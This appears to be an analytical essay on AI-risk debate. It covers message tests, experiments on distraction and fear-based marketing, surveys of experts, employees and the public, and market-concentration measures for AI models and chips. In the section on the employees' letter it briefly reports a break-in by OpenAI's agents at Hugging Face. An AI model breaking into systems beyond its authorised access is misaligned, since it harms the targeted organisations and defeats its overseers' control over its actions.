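The researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and they want the public to demand regulation. They believe the existential risk is real, so they had no obvious reason to want messages about it to fail. But the Seismic Foundation's earlier polling had already led them to expect that messages about jobs and relationships would work better. They offer three explanations for the result, which the message test didn't check: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to care about dangers unlike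 anything in their own lives.

This method also can't show that warnings about extinction fail to persuade anyone. Every question produces one winner and one loser, so some theme would finish last even if all 18 messages were highly persuasive. People also said what would move them to act, but they might not follow through. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to their own job with politics. They tended to think it was up to them to retrain. So the winning theme might produce fewer petitions than its score suggests.

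Still, the test weakens the claim that companies warn of extinction to scare ordinary voters into demanding rules. A company with that aim would have little reason to talk about extinction rather than jobs, which Amodei has also talked about. The result matters less if the intended audience is investors or senators, who may respond to different things.

Messages about inequality scored low overall, so someone who thinks AI is concentrating wealth can't assume that saying so will alarm the public. These messages did better among people aged 25 to 34.

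### Whether danger makes a product attractive

The Zurich experiments are only partly relevant to fear-based marketing. They show that warnings can make AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe, but they don't show that people then find it more useful or want to buy it.

Even the higher capability ratings are ambiguous, because people could give them if AI seemed more powerful or if it seemed less reliable, and only the first impression would help sell AI. The experiments also collected ratings of AI's benefits, which the article plots for each group, but its text describes regressions only for the two kinds of risk.

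Study 2 came closer by measuring the "perceived power of AI". If the extinction headlines raised that rating, it would be direct evidence that frightening people about AI makes them think it is more capable. The article's main text lists the measure but gives no result for it. Hoes and Gilardi deposited their data and code at Harvard Dataverse, so anyone who makes the marketing argument can check this part of it.

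Older research on television shows that a warning can attract people to what it warns about. In 1996 the psychologists Brad Bushman and Angela Stack published three experiments on labels for violent programmes, which Wren summarises in *Forbidden Fruit vs. Tainted Fruit*. Bushman and Stack compared two theories. One, "tainted fruit", is that a warning puts viewers off because it implies that the programme is harmful. The other, "forbidden fruit", is that a warning draws viewers in because it threatens their freedom to watch.

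The results fit the forbidden-fruit theory better. In the first experiment, warning labels raised interest in violent programmes, especially when the warning came from an authority, the US Surgeon General. In the second, the labels raised interest most among people who scored high for reactance, the tendency to resist being told what to do. One questionnaire item was "if I am told what to do, I often do the opposite". In the third, warnings raised interest more than informational labels did. The informational label said that a film contained some violence, and the warning added that viewer discretion was advised.

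This is only a loose analogy for warnings about AI. If reactance explains the effect, the effect depends on someone seeming to interfere with the viewer's choice. Amodei's essays don't tell readers to stay away from Claude, so in this respect they are more like information labels than warnings. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview is a closer match, because most people couldn't get the model even if they wanted it.

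Warnings may well reduce the use of AI instead. *The guarded engagement loop*, an article on why people get less out of generative AI than they could, argues that users who perceive risk in the technology may become cautious and engage with it less. Fear would then hurt sales, at least among existing users, but it could still raise a company's share price if investors drew a different conclusion from the same warning.

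An experiment in China is better suited to studying the effect of who gives the warning. Zhang (2026), in *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, describes a survey of 635 adults in April 2026. The experiment varied whether AI's risks were visible and which of six sources the information came from. The sources included AI companies, scientists, governments and traditional media. Participants reported their trust in AI before and after.

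The published description includes this design but no results. The data could show whether a warning from a company changes trust differently from the same warning by a scientist. Two conditions and six sources make twelve groups of about 53 people, so only a fairly large difference between two groups would be distinguishable from chance. Trust also differs from belief in AI's power, so someone might trust a model less after a warning but value the company that makes it more.

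None of these experiments tested the central claim about fear-based marketing, that a warning makes people pay more for an AI product or for shares in the company that sells it. An experimenter could cheaply test the claim about products by giving business customers the same product announcement with or without a warning, then asking what they would pay.

For shares, economists would normally use an event study. They would estimate how a company's shares usually move with the market, and then see whether the shares did better than that on days when the company issued a warning:

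abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here β measures how strongly the shares usually follow the market, and α is their average return when the market doesn't move. OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares when they issued most of their warnings, so there is no daily price to study. Warnings also often coincide with new model releases, so it is hard to tell which moved the price.

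Even with good data, a study could miss an effect worth a lot of money. Suppose a company's shares typically move 2 per cent a day for reasons unrelated to the market, and it issues 25 warnings on separate days. The standard error of the average effect is 2 ÷ √25 = 0.4 per cent, so a study would usually fail to detect a true effect of 0.5 per cent per warning. For a company worth $1 trillion, an effect of that size is $5 billion per warning.

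### From a few headlines to years of coverage

The experiments on distraction have a different weakness, because by February 2024 everyone in them, including the control group, had lived through a year of news about AI and extinction. That news included the public statement of May 2023 in which scientists and chief executives compared the risk to pandemics and nuclear war. Hoes and Gilardi therefore measured the effect of five more headlines rather than how a public that had never heard the warnings would react. Still, after all that coverage, participants were more worried about bias, misinformation and job losses than about extinction, which is some evidence against distraction.

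The headlines were also more alarming than typical news coverage. *The guarded engagement loop* cites a large study of global media in which most AI headlines were neutral in tone. Five alarming headlines in a row are more than most readers see in one sitting, but far fewer than they would see over years of following the subject.

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, studied a longer exposure. They surveyed people before and after a talk, a two-sided conversation and a question session at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and matched the answers of 89 attendees. People who choose to attend an event about human extinction are not typical of the public, and Soares co-wrote the book. The surveys asked how probable a catastrophe was, how confident people were and how high a priority it should be, so the answers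 can't show whether attendees came to care less about present harms.

Search data give a rough idea of longer-term effects. Trippenbach and colleagues report that searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the 2023 statement and the international AI summit at Bletchley Park later that year. They rose only in late August 2025, when newspapers covered suicides linked to chatbots. If talk of extinction had used up the public's capacity for concern, a present harm would have had trouble drawing attention. But the data can't show how much sooner people might have noticed such harms if extinction had been in the news less.

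The more serious version of the distraction hypothesis concerns institutions. A person can worry about extinction without worrying less about bias, but journalists and legislators have limited time, and research funders have limited money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's finding is evidence against a simple distraction effect in individuals, but says that questions about agenda-setting, funding, expertise and regulators' attention remain open. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented social and environmental harms less visible.

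Researchers cannot randomly assign legislatures to hear warnings about extinction, so evidence on whether those warnings distract institutions from present harms will have to come from counting what institutions do. A researcher could compare hearings, grants and front pages before and after 2023, but ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 increased attention to every kind of AI risk at about the same time. A rise in hearings on bias would not rule out distraction, because the rise might have been larger without the talk of extinction. California's legislature passed dozens of AI and privacy bills in 2026 while also working on audits of AI, so its members could evidently deal with more than one subject. It is much harder to know whether they would have passed stronger protections against present harms in a quieter year.

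## Surveys of experts, employees and the public

In surveys, many researchers outside the frontier developers say they are worried about AI, and more of them worry about inequality and authoritarian control than about AI with badly chosen goals. This is evidence against the view that concern is mainly a sales pitch, since it should then be much rarer among people with nothing to sell. The strength of this evidence depends partly on who chose to answer.

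### A panel of 272 risk experts

The most detailed ranking comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), an expert survey that Saeri's team later compared with company reports. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions anonymously over several rounds, in this case in September, October and November 2025. Between rounds, panellists saw charts of everyone's ratings and unsigned comments explaining them, and could then change their answers. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

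The panel considered 24 risks over the five years to September 2030. For each risk, an expert spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). The points on the top level are the expert's probability of catastrophe, and the weighted average of the levels is the severity. For example, an expert who put 6, 12, 29, 35 and 18 points on the five levels would be giving an 18 per cent chance of catastrophe and a severity of:

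(6 × 1 + 12 × 2 + 29 × 3 + 35 × 4 + 18 × 5) ÷ 100 = 3.47

The panel's averages for "power centralization" were the same, 18.0 per cent and 3.47, which put it among the five most severe risks:

| Risk | Severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe with no new safeguards (95% interval) | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
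| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics (racing) | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 5% to 10% |

The last column covers a scenario in which governments and organisations make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. In that scenario, only five of the 24 risks stayed above 10 per cent. Three are in the table, and the others were environmental harm (12 per cent) and inequality and unemployment (11 per cent). One panellist thought power centralization would persist because the companies that develop AI are also best placed to benefit from it.

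The order of the top five means little, since their severity ratings differ by at most 0.05. Only people who claimed expertise in a risk rated its severity, about 80 of them for power centralization, and specialists may exaggerate the importance of their own subject. But all 272 experts could also pick up to three risks that worried them most, and 23.5 per cent picked power centralization. Only weapons and cyberattacks were picked more often, at 26.8 per cent. If everyone had picked three risks at random, each risk would have been picked by 12.5 per cent of experts on average (3 ÷ 24).

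These numbers are easy to misread because both "power centralization" and "catastrophe" are defined broadly. The first covers unfair distribution of AI's benefits as well as control by a few, so 18 per cent is not the panel's estimate of an AI-enabled coup. A catastrophe meant, for example, "more than 1 million deaths or more than USD $100B in financial loss" or, for harm to democracy, "Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in". A loss of $100 billion is less than 0.1 per cent of the world's yearly output, and Saeri and colleagues accept that authoritarian lock-in might be far worse than the million deaths at the same level of the scale. Two experts who both gave 18 per cent may therefore have been imagining very different events.

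The percentages are also the panel's beliefs, since there is no record of past five-year periods with advanced AI from which to measure frequencies. The intervals in the table show how uncertain the panel's average is, but not whether the whole panel is too gloomy. Saeri and colleagues warn that specialists often assign much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). Disagreement was also greater for risks with no historical record, including power centralization.

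The panel gave 18 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe by September 2030 with no new safeguards, and the other six more than 5 per cent. Those probabilities add up to at least 2.1 expected catastrophes (18 × 0.10 + 6 × 0.05), although one event could count under several risks. If none has happened by that date, the panel was probably too pessimistic. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reported the result as a single 10 per cent chance of catastrophic harm from AI, less than half the chance the panel gave for dangerous capabilities alone.

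### Who sat on the panel

Only nine of the 227 panellists whose type of employer the paper lists worked at frontier AI companies, while 102 worked at universities, 54 at other research organisations and 12 in government. The paper pools everyone's ratings, so they don't show whether academics and company staff disagreed. But the nine company employees could not have produced the result for power centralization by themselves. Even if all nine were among the 80 or so people who rated it, and each gave a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe, the others would still have averaged about 15 per cent.

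Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design. Saeri and colleagues say that the bank did not influence the data or the analysis, though two of its employees are among the 188 listed authors. A bank has no obvious reason to make AI sound dangerous, but some of the other authors' employers do. Credo AI and Trustible, for example, sell software for managing AI's risks, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company works on insuring against them. Many of the authors also sat on the panel, so a panelist with no stake in a frontier developer could still have a stake in alarm about AI.

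A larger problem is that the panel consisted of people who already studied AI's harms. To qualify, they needed two years of relevant work or three substantial publications on AI governance and risk. The researchers recruited them through invitations, colleagues' nominations, professional networks and a public self-nomination form.

### Researchers across the field

*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, by the research group AI Impacts, avoids part of this problem by surveying people who publish AI research of any kind. The group collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026, so they predate the security breaches of 2026. It invited everyone it could reach who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). That came to 19,874 people, and about 10 per cent replied.

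The median respondent gave a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", up from 5 per cent in 2023. The mean was higher, at 18.3 per cent, because some respondents gave very high figures. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance.

But researchers worried about other things more. AI Impacts asked which scenarios over the next 30 years deserved substantial or extreme concern:

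| Scenario | Share who thought it deserved substantial or extreme concern |
| --- | --- |
| AI makes it easier to spread false information | 83% |
| Large-scale manipulation of public opinion | 77% |
| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control people; inequality grows; dangerous groups get powerful tools | 69% to 72% |
| Powerful AI has badly chosen goals | 46% |

These answers fit the claim that AI threatens to concentrate power better than they fit the idea that researchers are repeating their industry's warnings about extinction. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart found the same worries about authoritarian control and inequality among more than half of respondents in the 2023 survey. But neither scenario is quite the one Gates describes, because someone could fear that China's government will use AI to watch its citizens without thinking that Altman or Amodei has too much power.

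The respondents also disagreed about how fast AI should develop. When AI Impacts asked which pace of development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34 per cent chose a faster one, 34 per cent a slower one and 29 per cent the current one.

Small changes in wording can alter such answers a great deal. In one survey, respondents gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked the similar question of when every occupation could be automated, they gave an even chance by 2098. Another survey asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their main concern, and only 3 per cent named existential risk, Portfolio reports. A person can still give extinction a 10 per cent chance while spending more time worrying about fake videos. But a claim such as "half of AI researchers fear extinction" depends as much on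 the question asked as on the researchers' views.

The same survey of 4,000 is one of the few to compare academics with people in industry. According to Tech Brew (2025), 25 per cent of people working in the AI industry thought companies should be free to train models on any publicly available data, compared with 20 per cent of the British public. Academics sided with the public, and were even more likely to want companies to get creators' explicit permission. So employers' interests may influence researchers' opinions a little. But this question was about copyright, so it doesn't show whether industry researchers exaggerate or understate danger. AI Impacts' sample doesn't help much either because, as Portfolio notes, it probably contains too few people from frontier companies, which now publish less at the venues it drew on.

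Interviews give a better idea of what worries people close to the work. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers, 20 of whom considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks. The most common concerns were concentration of power and rapid progress out of public view. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the systems best at coding or research for themselves. If that happens, only a few organizations will have the most powerful AI, whether or not it obeys them.

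Two smaller surveys from the autumn of 2026 found similar disagreement about catastrophe. Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers in October, and 30 per cent found it highly plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, according to Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Almost half expected AI's long-term effect to be good, and most thought the main dangers came from how people use it. Svenska Dagbladet, a Swedish newspaper, asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of human extinction or a comparable loss of human control before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at one university put the risk at 60 to 80 per cent, while others called the evidence very weak or refused to guess.

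### The self-selection objection

Critics can object that people who think AI is dangerous are more likely to study its dangers and to answer a survey about them. Saeri and colleagues admit that their panel may be systematically more concerned than other experts. The bias can be very large. At the Harvard event on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Kestin and Soares asked the audience an adapted version of AI Impacts' extinction question. The median answer before the talk was in the 40 to 60 per cent range, compared with 5 per cent among AI researchers in 2023, although differences in wording and timing explain some of the gap.

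AI Impacts' survey is less exposed to the first kind of selection, but 90 per cent of the people it invited didn't answer. A reader who commented on Grace (2024), in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, argued that many AI researchers don't seem very concerned about risk, so they may never have opened the invitation to the 2023 survey. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust the method is. Still, since the 2023 survey the response rate has fallen from 15 to 10 per cent and the median estimate has doubled, so part of the increase could come from a change in who answered.

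We can work out roughly how much damage non-response could do. Suppose that researchers who ignored the 2024 survey were only half as likely as respondents to give extinction or disempowerment at least a 10 per cent chance. The share among everyone invited would then be:

0.1 × 51% + 0.9 × 25.5% ≈ 28%

That is much lower than 51 per cent but still more than a quarter of the field. The worry would be limited to a small minority only if almost nobody who did not answer the survey shared it.

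Selection can also bias surveys in the other direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. These researchers may expect AI to arrive sooner than it will, and people who thought AI would probably end in disaster might never have gone into machine learning. We don't know which bias is larger.

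Self-selection is also a better explanation for how worried people are than for what worries them most. If the AI Impacts respondents had mainly been people who fear losing control of AI, they should have ranked AI with badly chosen goals near the top of their concerns, but it came well below authoritarian control and inequality. This argument is weaker for the Delphi panel, which deliberately included governance specialists, who may care about power for professional reasons.

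Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, says scientific claims must be falsifiable, so that people can prove or disprove them (Scripps News, *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*). Opinion surveys can't make a prediction of extinction testable, even with better samples. They are much better evidence of who is worried than of whether those people are right.

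### Employees and "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, twelve days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in by OpenAI's agents, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published the letter "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies signed it, including Amodei and two of his co-founders. A day later the letter had 1,224 signatories, and OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

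Employees who own shares in these companies are interested parties, but it is hard to say which position would benefit them financially. According to the letter's opening, the leading companies think they could be close to automating AI research, which an investor may find more exciting than frightening. But a slowdown would delay the products that are supposed to justify the share price. An agreed slowdown might suit the leading companies best, because they would save money without losing their lead.

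Those are mostly reasons for a company to like the letter, and much weaker reasons for an ordinary employee to sign it. If the letter raised the value of a signatory's company by 1 per cent, and all 1,134 signatures contributed equally, someone with $1 million in the company's shares would gain about $9 by signing. A founder with billions of dollars in shares and a famous name has far more to gain, so we should give less weight to Amodei's signature than to an engineer's.

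Pressure at work may matter more than shares. Altman said OpenAI helped to shape the letter's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and senior executives signed it. So signing took much less courage than resigning before one's shares vest, as Coxon did. The letter also asked for little that would cost the companies money soon. It called for the means to slow down "if it ever becomes necessary", as Nolan (2026) put it in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The letter is good evidence that concern inside the companies goes well beyond their chief executives, but it doesn't show how common that concern is, since people who disagreed had nothing to sign.

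Some employees raise the conflict of interest themselves. The non-profit Palisade Research published interviews with 12 current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that one of them, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, invited viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI laboratory pays her. Her colleague Neel Nanda put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent or more, and said he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risk. That is a respectable reason to stay, but it also means his job makes sense only if the danger is real. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and admits that safety teams are overrepresented among them.

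### The public

The public is more pessimistic about AI than experts are, although most people have no shares in a frontier developer and no career in AI safety. Portfolio reports that in a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 17 per cent of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 56 per cent of AI experts. If concern about AI came mainly from the people who profit from it, we would expect experts to be more pessimistic than the public.

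Polls by advocacy groups find broad support for restraint, but need to be read with more caution. According to NDTV, the AI Policy Institute found that 83 per cent of Americans favoured regulating AI or slowing its development. That figure combines people who want a halt with people who might be content with labels on fake videos. In the same poll, 65 per cent said US companies should pace development even if China would not agree to do the same, a more demanding position because it accepts a possible disadvantage. The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on existential risk, found in 2024 that more than half of Americans were concerned about existential threats from AI.

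None of these results shows that the public fears concentrated wealth or power in particular, because a person may expect AI to be bad for the country over jobs, fraud or children's schoolwork. In the message test by Trippenbach and colleagues, warnings about inequality moved people less than warnings about jobs, so the public may not share the experts' worry about power.

The public's pessimism about AI probably doesn't come from believing the companies' boasts. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a forecasting project, found that the public expected less progress than experts did in 71 per cent of cases, according to Portfolio. For 2030, the experts thought generative AI might assist with 18 per cent of American working hours, while the median member of the public said 10 per cent. If fear of AI spread mainly through exaggerated claims about its power, the public should expect more from AI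 than the experts do, since it likes the prospect less.

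## Measurements of concentration in the AI industry

Market shares are easier to check than experts' fears that AI is centralising power, and those fears aren't evidence that it is. By market share, the supply of AI chips is extremely concentrated. How concentrated the market for AI models looks depends on whether share is measured by amount of text or by money.

### How the index works

Written as a formula, with each s standing for one firm's percentage share, the HHI is:

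HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A market of ten equal firms, with 10 per cent each, scores 10 × 10² = 1,000. A firm with 90 per cent of a market contributes 90² = 8,100. Its rivals add 10² = 100 if there is only one, and less if there are several, so the total is between 8,100 and 8,200.

Since 2023, US antitrust agencies have treated a market as highly concentrated if its HHI is above 1,800. A market split equally among five firms (2,000) exceeds that threshold, but one split equally among six (1,667) does not. The agencies' 2010 guidelines set the threshold at 2,500.

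Concentration differs from market power, which is the ability to raise prices or let quality slip without losing much business. A firm may have a large market share because its product is better, and it may avoid raising prices if new rivals could easily enter or if its customers have strong bargaining power.

### From models to minerals

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, applied the HHI to each stage of AI production, from the finished model back to the raw materials. The paper is a preprint by a single economist at the State University of New York. He published his data and code, but several of the figures come from market analysts' estimates rather than audited counts. These are some of his results, as of July 2026:

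| Stage | Largest share | HHI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use of AI models | 19% (one provider) | 1,149 |
| Cloud computing | 63% (three firms together) | 1,410 |
| Chip design software | 74% (three firms together) | 2,030 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 57% (one firm) | 4,174 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
| Leading-edge lithography | 100% (ASML) | 10,000 |
| Gallium production | 99% (China) | 9,804 |

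Only three companies make high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip. The Taiwanese company TSMC does nearly all of the advanced packaging that joins this memory to the processor. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits. Some chips also need the metal gallium.

Akimitsu concludes that the debate about competition has focused on models, the least concentrated stage. He adds that antitrust authorities can do little about the most concentrated stages, because those are under foreign or state control.

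The contrast between models and minerals comes partly from how he counts. For gallium, he treats China as a single firm. When he counts frontier models by their developers' country, the index is 5,539 for the first seven months of 2026, up from 2,977 in 2023, because nearly all come from the United States and China. The sharp rise in concentration from cloud computing to memory, packaging and lithography isn't affected, since those figures all compare companies.

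Akimitsu's conclusion about antitrust also overlooks a large American exception, Nvidia, which supplies about 86 per cent of AI accelerators, the specialised chips used to train and run models. He gives no concentration index for accelerators, but Nvidia's share alone would contribute 86² ≈ 7,400. US authorities can investigate Nvidia like any other American company.

A monopoly can hurt its customers by charging high prices or cutting off supply. Akimitsu uses a standard result from economics to tell which threat matters more. For a small price change, the percentage rise in a product's cost equals the percentage rise in an input's price multiplied by that input's share of the cost. If gallium made up 0.1 per cent of a chip's cost, doubling its price would raise that cost by only about 0.1 per cent. But a manufacturer that can't get any gallium can't make the chip. China began requiring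 export licences for gallium in 2023 and banned its export to the United States in 2024.

Price matters much more for accelerators. The research group Epoch AI estimates that servers make up 60 per cent of the total cost of owning a large AI data centre, so a 10 per cent rise in server prices would add about 6 per cent to the total.

### Counting tokens or counting dollars

Akimitsu's figure for models is the most relevant to Altman and Amodei, but it is also one of the least reliable. It comes from a single day's traffic on OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers send requests to many companies' models through one account. OpenRouter ranks models by the number of tokens, or small pieces of text, they process, so a million tokens from a nearly free model count as much as a million from the most expensive one. The figure also excludes requests that customers send directly to a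 company such as Anthropic.

OpenRouter's customers also use open-weight models unusually often. The investor Tunguz (2026) reports in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* that these models handled 69.1 per cent of OpenRouter's traffic from named models in one week of 2026, but that they are still only a fraction of AI use overall. Akimitsu calls his figure a proxy because it comes from a single platform.

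The index is higher when it is based on spending, even on the same platform. Vantage's *OpenRouter Provider Economics* estimates that OpenAI receives 26.4 per cent of what customers spend through OpenRouter. Anthropic receives 17.0 per cent directly and another 6.5 per cent through a service on Amazon's cloud. If we combine Anthropic's two shares and add up the squares of all the shares Vantage lists, the HHI is at least 1,530.

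Concentration is higher still among business customers. Anthropic has 32 per cent of business use of models through programming interfaces, OpenAI 25 per cent and Google 20 per cent, according to *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026). Those three shares alone contribute 32² + 25² + 20² = 2,049 to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index.

| What is counted | HHI for AI models |
| --- | --- |
| Frontier models released in 2025, by developer (Akimitsu) | about 490 |
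| Tokens on OpenRouter, July 2026 (Akimitsu) | 1,149 |
| Spending on OpenRouter (from Vantage's shares) | at least 1,530 |
| Business use (from *The Inference Bottleneck*'s shares) | at least 2,049 |

The companies' total revenue suggests a similar answer. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue (recent revenue projected over a year) had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Axios put OpenAI's near $70 billion in late September, also from unnamed sources. If those figures are right, the two companies alone would push the index above 1,800 unless all other developers together earned at least $90 billion a year from their models:

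(70 ÷ 225)² + (65 ÷ 225)² ≈ 0.18, or an HHI of 1,800

Both revenue figures are uncertain. An earlier report, in August, put OpenAI's at just over $40 billion, so revenue would have had to grow extremely fast to reach the later figure. *The Inference Bottleneck* warns that estimates of Anthropic's revenue include money that customers pay to cloud companies reselling its models, which makes Anthropic look larger than it is. Still, Akimitsu's 1,149 is probably too low for the market in which OpenAI and Anthropic earn most of their money. Sacks exaggerates when he calls them a duopoly, since Google has a fifth of business use, but he is closer to the truth than the Townhall columnist who called AI one of America's most competitive sectors.

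Concentration among models seems to be falling. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) puts the HHI at 4,558 in early 2023 and 2,086 in early 2026. OpenAI's share fell from 65 to 34 per cent over that period, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek went from zero to 13 per cent in 18 months. The paper calls 2,086 "moderately concentrated", which is correct under the old US threshold but not the current one. The four largest firms still have 81 per cent of the market.

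That fall in concentration counts slightly against the idea that frontier developers have used safety rules to shut out rivals, because concentration should have risen after the rules took effect. But California's SB 53 passed only months before the last of these measurements, so it is too early to tell.

### Why a few companies might take the market

*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) makes the main economic case for expecting concentration. It argues that AI has large economies of scale, meaning that the cost per customer falls as a company grows. A developer pays once for the computing power, data and expert staff needed to train a model, however many people use it. AI also has economies of scope, meaning that some products cost less to make together than separately. The same model can write software, answer customers and summarise contracts, so a company that has trained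 it for one market can enter the others at little extra cost.

If economies of scale are strong enough, the result is a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two. Economists write this condition as:

C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

Here C is the cost of producing a given quantity, and Q₁ and Q₂ are the amounts two firms would produce. Suppose training a model costs $1 billion and answering everyone's requests costs $5 billion a year. One company could supply the market for $6 billion in the first year. Two companies would each have to train a model, so together they would spend $7 billion, about 17 per cent more.

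Korinek and Vipra also worry that the market may tip, meaning a small lead grows until one firm has nearly all the customers. The developer of a popular model could collect more user data, use it to improve the model and attract still more users. Their other worry is vertical integration, in which one company controls several stages of production, such as the cloud, the model and the office software that uses it.

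But in November 2024 they found fierce competition. In September 2023 they had described a market in which OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead. Little more than a year later, 16 laboratories had models that surpassed the original GPT-4, and the best models were close substitutes. Users comparing OpenAI's top model with Google's would prefer OpenAI's only about 55 per cent of the time.

They compared this to Bertrand competition, in which firms selling nearly identical products keep undercutting each other until the price barely covers the cost of serving one more customer. That price leaves nothing to pay for training, so developers can continue only while investors fund it, and those with the poorest backers will eventually have to give up. Fierce competition now could therefore be an early stage of concentration.

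Few companies can afford to compete like this for long. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77 per cent from the year before, according to Tom's Hardware. Much of that pays for data centres that handle customers' requests, so not all of it is a cost of entry, as training is. The clearest example of successful entry is xAI, founded by the billionaire Elon Musk, which had one of the three highest-rated models within 17 months. Korinek and Vipra take this as proof that newcomers can challenge the leaders if they are willing to spend enough, though that condition is hard to meet.

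### Why the market might stay open

In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (2026), the philosopher Goldstein and the law professor Salib argue that the AI industry isn't a monopoly and probably won't become one. Both are affiliated with the Center for AI Safety, whose political arm co-sponsored SB 1047, so opposition to regulation is unlikely to have motivated their argument.

They accept that training is expensive, but argue that its cost matters only relative to the size of the market. The $1 billion and $5 billion in the example above are roughly their figures for OpenAI, which they expected to bring in more than $13 billion in revenue in 2025. That much revenue leaves room for several companies to pay for training.

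Their $1 billion is a guess at the cost of one training run, and it leaves out research and failed experiments. The conclusion could also change if training costs grew faster than the market. If training cost $20 billion and answering requests still cost $5 billion, a second company would add 80 per cent to the total cost rather than 17 per cent. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* describes the cost of training frontier models as growing exponentially. So far, revenue has also grown very fast. Sherwood News reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue, which for a growing company is higher than what it earns in the year, was $6 billion in 2024 and over $20 billion in 2025. The 2026 figures are much higher.

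Goldstein and Salib's other main argument is that rivals can follow the leader cheaply. Researchers at Epoch AI estimate that the cost of training a model of a given ability halves about every eight months, so a model that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250 million in 16 months. Developers also need huge increases in computing power to get modest improvements, so a company with much less computing power can build a model nearly as good as the best. DeepSeek said it had trained its V3 model for just over $5 million, compared with over $100 million for GPT-4, a weaker model from the previous year. The $5 million excludes the cost of the research that made such cheap training possible, but Goldstein and Salib reply that others can now use that research.

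By one account, open-weight models consistently match what the best models could do six months earlier. If so, the developer of a leading model can charge a premium only until an open-weight model catches up. To recover $1 billion of training costs in six months, the developer would have to earn about $167 million a month beyond its running costs. If the lag were only four months, it would have to earn $250 million a month.

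OpenAI's reported revenue was nearly $6 billion a month in September, so even a short lead may be worth a great deal. Customers pay OpenAI and Anthropic even though free models are available. Vantage estimates that DeepSeek receives only 3.9 per cent of spending on OpenRouter, although open-weight models handle most of the traffic there. Open-weight models also still trail in quality. In September 2026 the Chinese company Xiaomi claimed a score of 46.3 for its best open-weight model on an index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, while Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58.

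Lower prices and changes at the top fit Goldstein and Salib's view better. OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens for its o3 model in 2025, and $1.25 for the more capable GPT-5 later that year. The lead also changes often, though only among a handful of companies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have all had a plausible claim to the world's best model within two or three years. On Artificial Analysis's index, models from OpenAI and Anthropic tied for first place on 7 September 2026, and by the end of the month Anthropic had the top two models.

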